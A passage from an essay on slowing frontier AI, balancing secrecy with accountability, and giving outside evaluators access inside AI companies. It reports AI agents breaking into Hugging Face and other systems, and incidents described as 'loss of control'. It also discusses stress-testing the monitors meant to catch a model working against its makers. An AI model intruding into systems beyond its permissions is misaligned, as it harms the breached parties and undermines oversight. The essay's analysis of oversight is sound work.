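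Amodei mostly wants the time for technical research. He adds that it would allow more public deliberation, but he doesn't wait for it to finish. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that because laws take time to pass, companies should set standards together in the meantime. This is a sensible response to the pacing problem, but it also shows how the problem can shift power to companies, which decide the standards if the law is always late.

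Other heads of AI companies, including Altman, supported him, but governments were less keen. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the plan on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese state newspaper called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Under the proposal, as described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk or lacked safeguards to match its capabilities. After a large jump in capability, a company would have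 to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one.

Anthropic took some smaller steps without waiting for a law. It is trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period, and it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban any AI too powerful for humans to control. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to shut out competitors. His first complaint resembles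 the worry about Bostrom's surveillance system, though a regulator with power over a few companies is much less dangerous than one that watches everybody.

Zvi supports the plan in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that risk assessments and audits will have much force, because a company could satisfy the wording of the law and ignore its purpose. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Trump could also veto any such law, though the new Congress may be more willing to pass one.

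The waiting period would give legislators only limited help. The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months to go from proposal, in April 2021, to law, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared during that time, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs six months to build each new generation of AI. In 40 months it would complete six generations, or four if it had to stop for three months after each one, so the law would still be four generations behind. Three months is long enough to test a model, but courts and parliaments would need a much longer delay, or laws that don't go out of date with each new model.

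### When living standards stop rising

Some economists think slower progress harms institutions. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), Benjamin Friedman argued that a society tends to become more tolerant, fairer and more committed to democracy when most people's living standards are rising, and tends to become less so when they stagnate.

Friedman's explanation is that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. If they are better off than they were ten years ago, they worry less about whether immigrants or a minority group are gaining on them. Otherwise, they can feel successful only by doing better than somebody else. A rich country that stops growing could therefore become less tolerant than a poorer one that is growing quickly.

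Friedman supported this mainly with history. In the United States, the hard years for farmers in the 1880s and 1890s brought a wave of segregation laws in the South, while Congress passed the major civil rights laws of the 1960s during a long boom. But southern states could pass segregation laws partly because the federal government had stopped protecting black citizens' rights in 1877. Friedman admitted that the United States in the 1930s was a large exception. It became, in many ways, a more generous society during its worst depression, while Germany turned to Hitler.

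Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch tested a related idea with much more data in *Going to Extremes* (2016), which covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 per cent on average, so a party with 10 per cent of the vote would typically rise to 13 per cent. Governments' majorities also shrank, and parliaments became more divided.

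This finding supports Friedman less than it first appears to, because Funke and his co-authors did not see the same pattern after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that didn't start in the financial system. If slow growth were enough to push voters to the far right, ordinary recessions should do it too. They suggest that voters may see a financial crisis as inexcusable, the result of bad policy and favouritism. Most of the political effects also faded within about ten years, which matters a great deal for an argument about the far future.

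Other research is also mixed. Richer countries are more often democracies, but Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues found in 2008 that the link disappeared when they compared each country with itself over time. Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone found that in sub-Saharan Africa, droughts that cut people's incomes tended to lead to more democracy, perhaps because people had less to lose by challenging their rulers. Hard times may therefore threaten bad institutions as well as good ones.

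New technology can push voters towards political extremes. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated how exposed each person was to automation, partly from how quickly their country was adopting industrial robots. The more exposed people were, the more they supported the radical right. Robots presumably raised total output, but the workers they threatened got little of the benefit. Friedman's argument depends on most people sharing in the gains, so a technology that makes a country richer while many of its citizens end up worse off could do the same political damage as stagnation.

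### Stagnation and cultural drift

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill worries about a much longer slowdown. He suggests that growth could stall for centuries, because new ideas are getting harder to find and the world's population will probably start to shrink, leaving fewer people to look for them. He fears that humanity would be stuck with dangerous technologies without the defences against them. Economists who model growth and existential risk share this concern. MacAskill thinks stagnation would end once even one society resumed sustained innovation. That is more likely if the world contains many different societies, so an institution strong enough to slow technology everywhere might also make innovation harder to restart.

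Robin Hanson, the economist who opposes the long reflection, has a different worry, which he calls cultural drift. He believes that norms, like species, stay healthy partly through selection. When the world had many small, poor societies, those with harmful norms often starved or lost wars, and the survivors' norms spread. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, and wealth and peace protect them from the results of their mistakes. His main example is that birth rates have fallen below the level needed to replace the population in most of the world, and no country has found a reliable way to raise them.

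The number of independent cultures greatly affects the chance that the whole world adopts a given ruinous norm. Suppose each culture has a 10 per cent chance of adopting it. If the world shares one culture, the chance that everyone adopts it is 1 in 10. If there are three cultures and they decide independently, the chance falls to 1 in 1,000.

Hanson's theory can support either side of the argument about the pace of technological change. He thinks cultures drift partly because the world is changing too fast for selection to keep up, and slower technological change would help with that. But if governments slowed technology by agreeing on the same policies everywhere, they would reduce the variety and rivalry that he considers healthy. His theory is also hard to test, and it leaves out the possibility that people can be persuaded to abandon a bad norm. Quakers, for example, turned against the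 slave trade without their society collapsing first.

### Which technologies make people richer?

Friedman and MacAskill discuss growth in the whole economy, but differential technological development delays only selected technologies. Their arguments therefore apply only if those technologies produce a large part of growth.

Suppose incomes would normally grow by 2 per cent a year. If a government delays a technology that would have contributed a fortieth of that growth, incomes grow by 1.95 per cent instead, and after ten years they are about 0.5 per cent lower than they would have been, a difference hardly anyone would notice. If the technology would have contributed half of all growth, incomes are about 9 per cent lower, which is the kind of disappointment Friedman had in mind.

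Experiments that make viruses deadlier contribute almost nothing to living standards, so the growth argument is no reason to allow them. AI is much harder to judge. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that it would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years, though he was writing before the systems that alarmed Amodei existed. Amodei expects AI to greatly accelerate growth but also to cause serious economic disruption. If it puts many people out of work, slowing it down might do more for tolerance than speeding it up.

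Investors have put enormous sums into AI, so a sudden ban could bring down share prices and perhaps the industry's lenders. That might cause the kind of financial crisis after which, Funke and his co-authors found, far-right parties do well. This risk is a good reason to slow a large industry gradually and announce the rules early, but it doesn't apply to a technology that nobody has invested in yet, such as mirror life.

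### What people do with the extra time

Koh and Sanguanmoo note that scaling up a technology slowly gives people time to put economic policies and legal rules in place. Britain's experience with human embryos shows how this can work.

After doctors delivered the first test-tube baby in 1978, people disagreed bitterly about whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on embryos. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Two years later it recommended allowing research under licence, but only for the first 14 days after fertilisation. In 1985 members of parliament voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned the research, but it ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients then spent five years explaining the work to the public, while a voluntary body licensed it. In 1990 parliament voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research.

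The technology happened to move slowly enough for this to succeed. Until 2016, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for anywhere near 14 days, so scientists had no reason to challenge the limit for over thirty years. The debate was open, and the government had given a specific group a specific question to answer.

Britain had far more time to regulate asbestos, and used it badly. A factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. The government began to regulate dust in asbestos factories in 1931, but did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and the companies that sold asbestos had a strong incentive to dispute the evidence. If the use of asbestos had spread more slowly, fewer people would have been exposed, but another ten years would probably not have led to a better law.

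AI resembles both cases in some ways. Evidence of its dangers is emerging quickly, which makes early action easier than it was with asbestos, but many powerful companies and governments would rather not slow down. So far, nobody has given a public body the job of deciding how society should use any time gained by slowing down.

The effect also depends on which stage people delay. Judges and regulators learn largely from real cases, and they get none while a technology stays in the laboratory. If it spreads slowly and in public, they gain time and experience. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, thought that AI research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them could prevent a good deal of misuse, but if a company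 keeps a powerful model to itself for a year and tells nobody what it can do, courts and legislators will be no better prepared at the end of the year.

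## Can dangerous knowledge be restricted while institutions stay accountable?

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission was hiding the design of the atomic bomb, which other countries could have used to build one. It was also hiding that doctors had injected patients with plutonium without their consent. Disclosing this would mostly have helped the patients and the lawyers representing them.

Secrecy can hide dangerous technical details, or it can hide the conduct of the people who hold them, including how they spend money, what risks they take and what they do when something goes wrong. The decay that worried Bradshaw comes mainly from hidden conduct, because officials can repeat a mistake or an abuse for years if nobody outside can see it. If a government could hide the instructions for making a deadly virus and still show the public how its scientists behave, it would avoid much of the damage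 he feared.

### Where detail and conduct overlap

The information needed to hold an institution accountable is often easy to separate from the dangerous knowledge it holds. A laboratory that studies deadly viruses can publish its budget, its safety rules and every accident without releasing any genetic sequences. In 2010, the American government published the size of its nuclear stockpile without revealing how to design a warhead.

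Sometimes, though, information about conduct gives away technical details. If a laboratory listed everything it bought, an expert might work out which method it was using. Even silence can be revealing, as when Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In other cases, outsiders can't judge the conduct without seeing the technical details. A critic couldn't have judged whether the engineers of Reagan's missile shield had overlooked an obvious trick without knowing which decoys they had tested.

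The hardest case is a danger whose existence is itself secret, as in Bostrom's example of easy nuclear weapons. Citizens would then have to rely on someone who knew the reason for the restrictions but didn't answer to the people enforcing them.

Someone also has to decide which details are dangerous, and the people who know enough to decide are usually the ones whose conduct is in question. Reagan's order against hiding misconduct left the decision with them. Under most of the better proposals, someone else makes at least part of that decision.

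### Telling the right people first

Gregory Lewis, who replied to Bradshaw, favours differential disclosure, which means releasing information so that it helps well-meaning actors more than dangerous ones. This often means publishing it. Secrecy achieves little if nobody wants to misuse the information, or if the people who do can't act on it. If dangerous actors already know it, publication lets everyone else catch up. But Lewis points out that Al-Qaeda began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them. He thinks it is sometimes better to tell only well-meaning people, where that is possible.

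Computer security offers a working example. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and they agree on a date for publishing it. Before that date, the maker writes a fix and users install it. Project Zero, a team of researchers at Google, normally gives companies 90 days. In 2021 companies took 52 days on average to fix the flaws the team reported, down from about 80 in 2018.

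The deadline helps prevent one of the causes of decay that Kantrowitz identified, the survival of cherished errors. A company can't keep an embarrassing flaw hidden, because an outsider will publish it. Ashish Arora and three colleagues found in 2010 that, at any given time, a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was already public. The threat of publication presumably has a similar but weaker effect.

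It is hard to decide who should learn of a security flaw first. In June 2017 researchers told the chip maker Intel about serious flaws in its processors. Intel warned some of its customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but American security officials learned of the flaws from the news the following January. Fixes can also help attackers, who study them to find the flaw. In March 2017 the makers of a widely used web program fixed a flaw, and two months later hackers used it to break into Equifax, a credit agency that had not installed the fix. They stole the records of about 147 million people. Lewis adds that criminals trade what they know while honest researchers wait.

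AI makes the waiting period harder to set. OpenAI has a five-stage plan for handling the flaws that AI systems find. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the plan as drawn from PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The people who maintain a program decide who learns of a flaw first. But the longer they take, the more likely somebody else's AI is to find the same flaw. If attackers have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it each day, they have about a 9 per cent chance of finding it within 90 days. If AI raises the daily chance to 1 per cent, the 90-day chance rises to about 60 per cent.

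According to Axios, OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking functions of its model GPT-6 Astra to selected testers. This gives some defenders a chance to find their own weaknesses before criminals have a similar tool, and OpenAI can still publish how the model behaves in tests. But OpenAI decides who gets this protection, and a hospital it leaves out may be worse off than before if a rival company soon releases a similar model to everyone. The public therefore has a reason to know how OpenAI chooses.

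Differential disclosure works less well for the knowledge that most worries long-termists. A researcher can safely publish a software flaw once everyone has fixed it, but a method for making a virus deadlier stays dangerous until there is a good defence, which could take decades. Without a publication date, differential disclosure becomes ordinary secrecy within a slightly larger group, whose members may start to protect one another.

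### Open research beside secret research

Kantrowitz (1989) wanted governments to fund open research programmes that were "uncoupled" from the classified ones. If nobody with access to secrets chose the open researchers' topics, the choice of topics would not reveal any secrets. The open research would give citizens some independent knowledge with which to judge the government's secret decisions, though it would not reveal what those decisions were.

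Kantrowitz found support for this in an objection from Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA. Inman feared that a handful of mathematicians working openly on cryptography would show other countries that their codes were weak, or invent codes that even the NSA couldn't break. Kantrowitz noticed that the NSA therefore seemed to believe other countries' best secret efforts would miss things that a few open researchers would find. If that was right, the NSA's own secret effort might be missing things too, and open research would give it early warning. He thought secret agencies had often been disastrously overconfident about their codes. In the Second World War, for example, the German navy went on trusting its Enigma machines while the British were reading its messages.

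Open programmes supply critics whose jobs don't depend on the secret project, so mistakes that insiders are attached to are less likely to survive. They also give the public something better to go on than rival experts who both cite secret evidence. They cost little and don't require anyone to declassify anything.

Open research programmes that check secret government work can fail in at least two ways. First, officials can dismiss any awkward result by saying that outsiders don't have all the facts, and sometimes the officials will be right. Outside critics of the Data Encryption Standard were correct that its key was too short but wrong to suspect its unexplained tables. Second, the open researchers might discover what the government is trying to hide. This would be a modest problem for research on missile decoys, because few people can build a missile, but a serious one for research on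 deadly viruses. An open programme in biology would probably have to concentrate on defences, such as vaccines and ways of cleaning the air, and even then it might occasionally produce a dangerous result by accident, as researchers did when they made a more lethal mousepox virus.

### Secrets that expire

Wartime secrecy orders on inventions lasted until all four reviewing agencies agreed to end them. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, Gross explains, an order lasts one year unless the agency that asked for it renews it, so in principle secrecy now ends by default. The inventor can also appeal.

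The government also uses the power much less than it did in wartime. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000, compared with one in 25 during the war.

But the yearly limit on secrecy orders did not apply during a national emergency. President Truman had declared one in December 1950 over the Korean War, and it stayed in force until 1978, so secrecy orders continued for more than 25 years without yearly renewal. Kantrowitz thought secrecy could work well in an emergency, but this emergency remained in force long after the fighting had ended.

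Gross writes that the Act "nominally" subjects orders to a yearly review, and the review does seem to end few of them. According to figures the Patent Office gave the Federation of American Scientists, a little over 5,000 orders were in force in 2010. Officials were adding roughly 106 a year. For the total to stay the same at that rate, the average order would have to last nearly 50 years. Some of these inventions may be dangerous enough to keep secret that long. But a review will not end many orders if the agency that wanted the secrecy conducts it and faces no penalty for renewing them.

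The right of appeal has a different weakness. An inventor who wants to sell her invention has a good reason to appeal, but the other people who might have benefited from it don't know it exists. George Davida got his secrecy order withdrawn with his university's help, which few inventors can count on.

Officials can also be tempted to extend secrecy to new purposes. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for public comments on whether it should impose secrecy to protect the country's "economic security". Because it asked publicly, industry groups and lawyers were able to object that such secrecy would discourage research and deprive inventors of technical information.

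### Which kinds of openness help in AI?

Secrecy orders cover one invention at a time, while Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers how open a whole field should be. At the time, leading companies published much of their AI research, and the recently founded OpenAI had openness in its name.

Bostrom asked how publishing more science and code would affect two problems that come with extremely capable AI. The control problem is how to design systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to make sure the people or institutions that gain power from these systems use it for the common good.

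Openness probably speeds up AI development, because researchers can build on one another's work. Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom expected safety researchers to be fairly open anyway, so extra openness would help them less than everyone else. But faster progress might also bring superintelligence in time to prevent catastrophes from other technologies. He thought the effect on speed would be modest and would matter mainly to people who give special weight to those alive today, some of whom might live long enough to benefit.

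He was more concerned about how close the race would become. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front. If a developer needs six months after finishing a system to make it safe, it can do that work with a year's lead, but with only three months' lead it would have to let a rival overtake it. A developer in a close race would also find it hard to adopt a safety measure that made its system much slower. And the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without safeguards, as with the unilateralist's curse.

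A close race makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for openness. Bostrom saw the appeal, but he thought a world with many independent powers might be unable to agree on how to control dangerous technologies. He also doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, partly because developers who share code may share its flaws. Overall, he judged that closer competition would probably raise existential risk.

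Openness also lets outsiders contribute, which could make AI both more powerful and safer. Bostrom suggested that safety would gain more, because developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about performance. They notice poor performance every day, but an unsafe system may seem fine until it causes a disaster. Outsiders may also care more about safety than a company's own staff do, since everyone benefits from safety and outsiders have no financial stake in the product.

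He therefore judged each kind of openness separately. Publishing safety techniques brings in outside critics and doesn't help rivals much. Publishing goals and plans lets people supervise a developer and favours projects whose aims many people share. It may also reassure rivals that they would still benefit if they came second, which gives them less reason to cut corners. Publishing code helps rivals directly and shows the public little about a company's intentions. Openness about capabilities gives society time to prepare but can also intensify the race.

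This fits the distinction between detail and conduct quite well. Code is mostly detail, while goals, plans and ways of making decisions are conduct. But safety techniques aren't always harmless. Researchers who cared about safety helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgements of its answers, which later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Bostrom had allowed for this by recommending openness about safety only if it did not "spill over too much into other forms of openness".

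Bostrom thought an AI developer might publish its code early on and stop when the AI race became dangerous. But a developer that can stop at any time hasn't really promised to share anything. OpenAI took roughly this path. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it refused to reveal the model's size or training methods, citing competition and safety.

### Reporting what went wrong

Outsiders need information about accidents quickly, and they can usually have it without the dangerous detail. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a wave of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Australia's government learned of that breach only after a delay. A company can tell a victim that its AI broke into a system without publishing how. Until the victim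 knows about the breach, it can't repair the system or warn the people whose records it holds.

The law can set a deadline for such warnings. California requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't read these reports, but the state must publish anonymized summaries from 2027. This keeps technical details secret, but it also hides the company's name, which customers and voters might reasonably want to know.

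Courts can sometimes make companies disclose more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He will have to prove this, and the lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over documents it would never have published voluntarily.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside investigators had already looked into the breach: two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another non-profit. They began with only two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually had six. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators,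 Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong.

The investigators were commendably open about this, and readers can allow for it. But three people could not have read everything in six days even if OpenAI had shown them every file. An inspection can fail because the inspectors lack time, as well as because someone hides things from them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

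Outside testers have usually examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how its staff react to a warning. To judge these procedures, an evaluator needs to be inside the company while the work is going on.

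In his September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit them and give them "employee-like access". More than 100 researchers and others then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, direct contact with the company's board and protection from retaliation. They would let companies remove some sensitive information from a report, but only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or personal privacy.

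Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a company might agree to this. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially valuable. Outside evaluators can see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions, so that everyone else can learn about the company's conduct. Kantrowitz thought corruption could spread when abuse was safe for the abuser, and this arrangement could make it much less safe.

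Companies were less generous in the contracts themselves. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic later became more flexible and in October gave METR the terms shown in the table. OpenAI announced pilot schemes with four organisations in November, and two of them published their terms in some detail.

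| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | A handful of models, selected evaluations and safety documents |
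| What the company can keep out of a report | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What evaluators can say about this | They can dispute it publicly | They can explain how it affects their conclusions | They can say whether it significantly affected their conclusions |

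Anthropic gives other evaluators less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce does not have "employee-like" access. Transluce also can't publish results about internal models, which is especially unfortunate. If the worst incidents can happen long before release, as Apollo Research argues, the public will hear least about the most dangerous stage. Transluce will send an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing. But the committee is part of the organisation being assessed, and outsiders won't know what it read or what it did in response.

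Evaluators at OpenAI also can't speak freely with its staff. Apollo Research may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. This should keep false rumours out of the reports, but it could also discourage employees from mentioning an error the company is attached to if they don't want their boss to find out.

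Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to work more closely with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the schemes as valuable work by credible people but concluded that they fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones was harsher, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

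The most useful part of these agreements may be the right to describe their limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish what it asked to see and which requests OpenAI refused. Readers can't see the withheld evidence, but they can tell roughly how much is missing and trust the report less if it is a lot. A company that refused every request would look bad, and it could hardly justify every refusal by saying the technical details were dangerous.

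OpenAI has also borrowed the idea of delayed disclosure from computer security. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company asked for time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and the rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "responsible disclosure periods". A delay is reasonable if an evaluator finds a way to switch off a model's safeguards. It makes much less sense if she finds that managers ignored warnings, because it then protects only the managers.

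### Who chooses and pays the inspectors?

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Such inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than 6 billion dollars on a set of trades, although an American regulator had dozens of examiners in the bank. The bank had left important figures out of its regular reports, and the examiners had failed to ask for them. Those examiners also had legal authority, whereas METR has only an agreement with Anthropic.

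Inspectors add some risk, because each is another person who could leak a secret or lose a laptop. METR, an AI evaluator, has reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public AI models. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Still, a spy who wanted the secrets of several AI companies might prefer to attack one evaluator that works with all of them.

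Money and friendship could gradually weaken inspections. METR has raised commitments of around $71 million, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But companies choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators who hope to be invited back some reason to soften their criticism. Goodfire, another of the four organisations working with OpenAI, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

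An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that this kind of dependence matters. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories responded by polluting less.

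When the law requires audits, as Illinois's audit law for AI does, a company can't cancel them after a bad report. But the Gujarat experiment suggests that a legal duty is not enough, since the factories there were already required to have audits. Who picks the auditor, where the fee comes from and whether anybody checks the work matter at least as much.

Checking an evaluator's work is harder in AI than in pollution control, where a second inspector can measure the same chimney again. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a company's monitoring would catch a model working against its makers, nobody may discover the mistake until such a model appears. Evaluators can partly solve this problem by staging the failure themselves. METR has already worked with OpenAI on a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring. A second team could run its own test without knowing the first team's results, then publish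 how many staged failures the monitors missed, but not how to repeat them.
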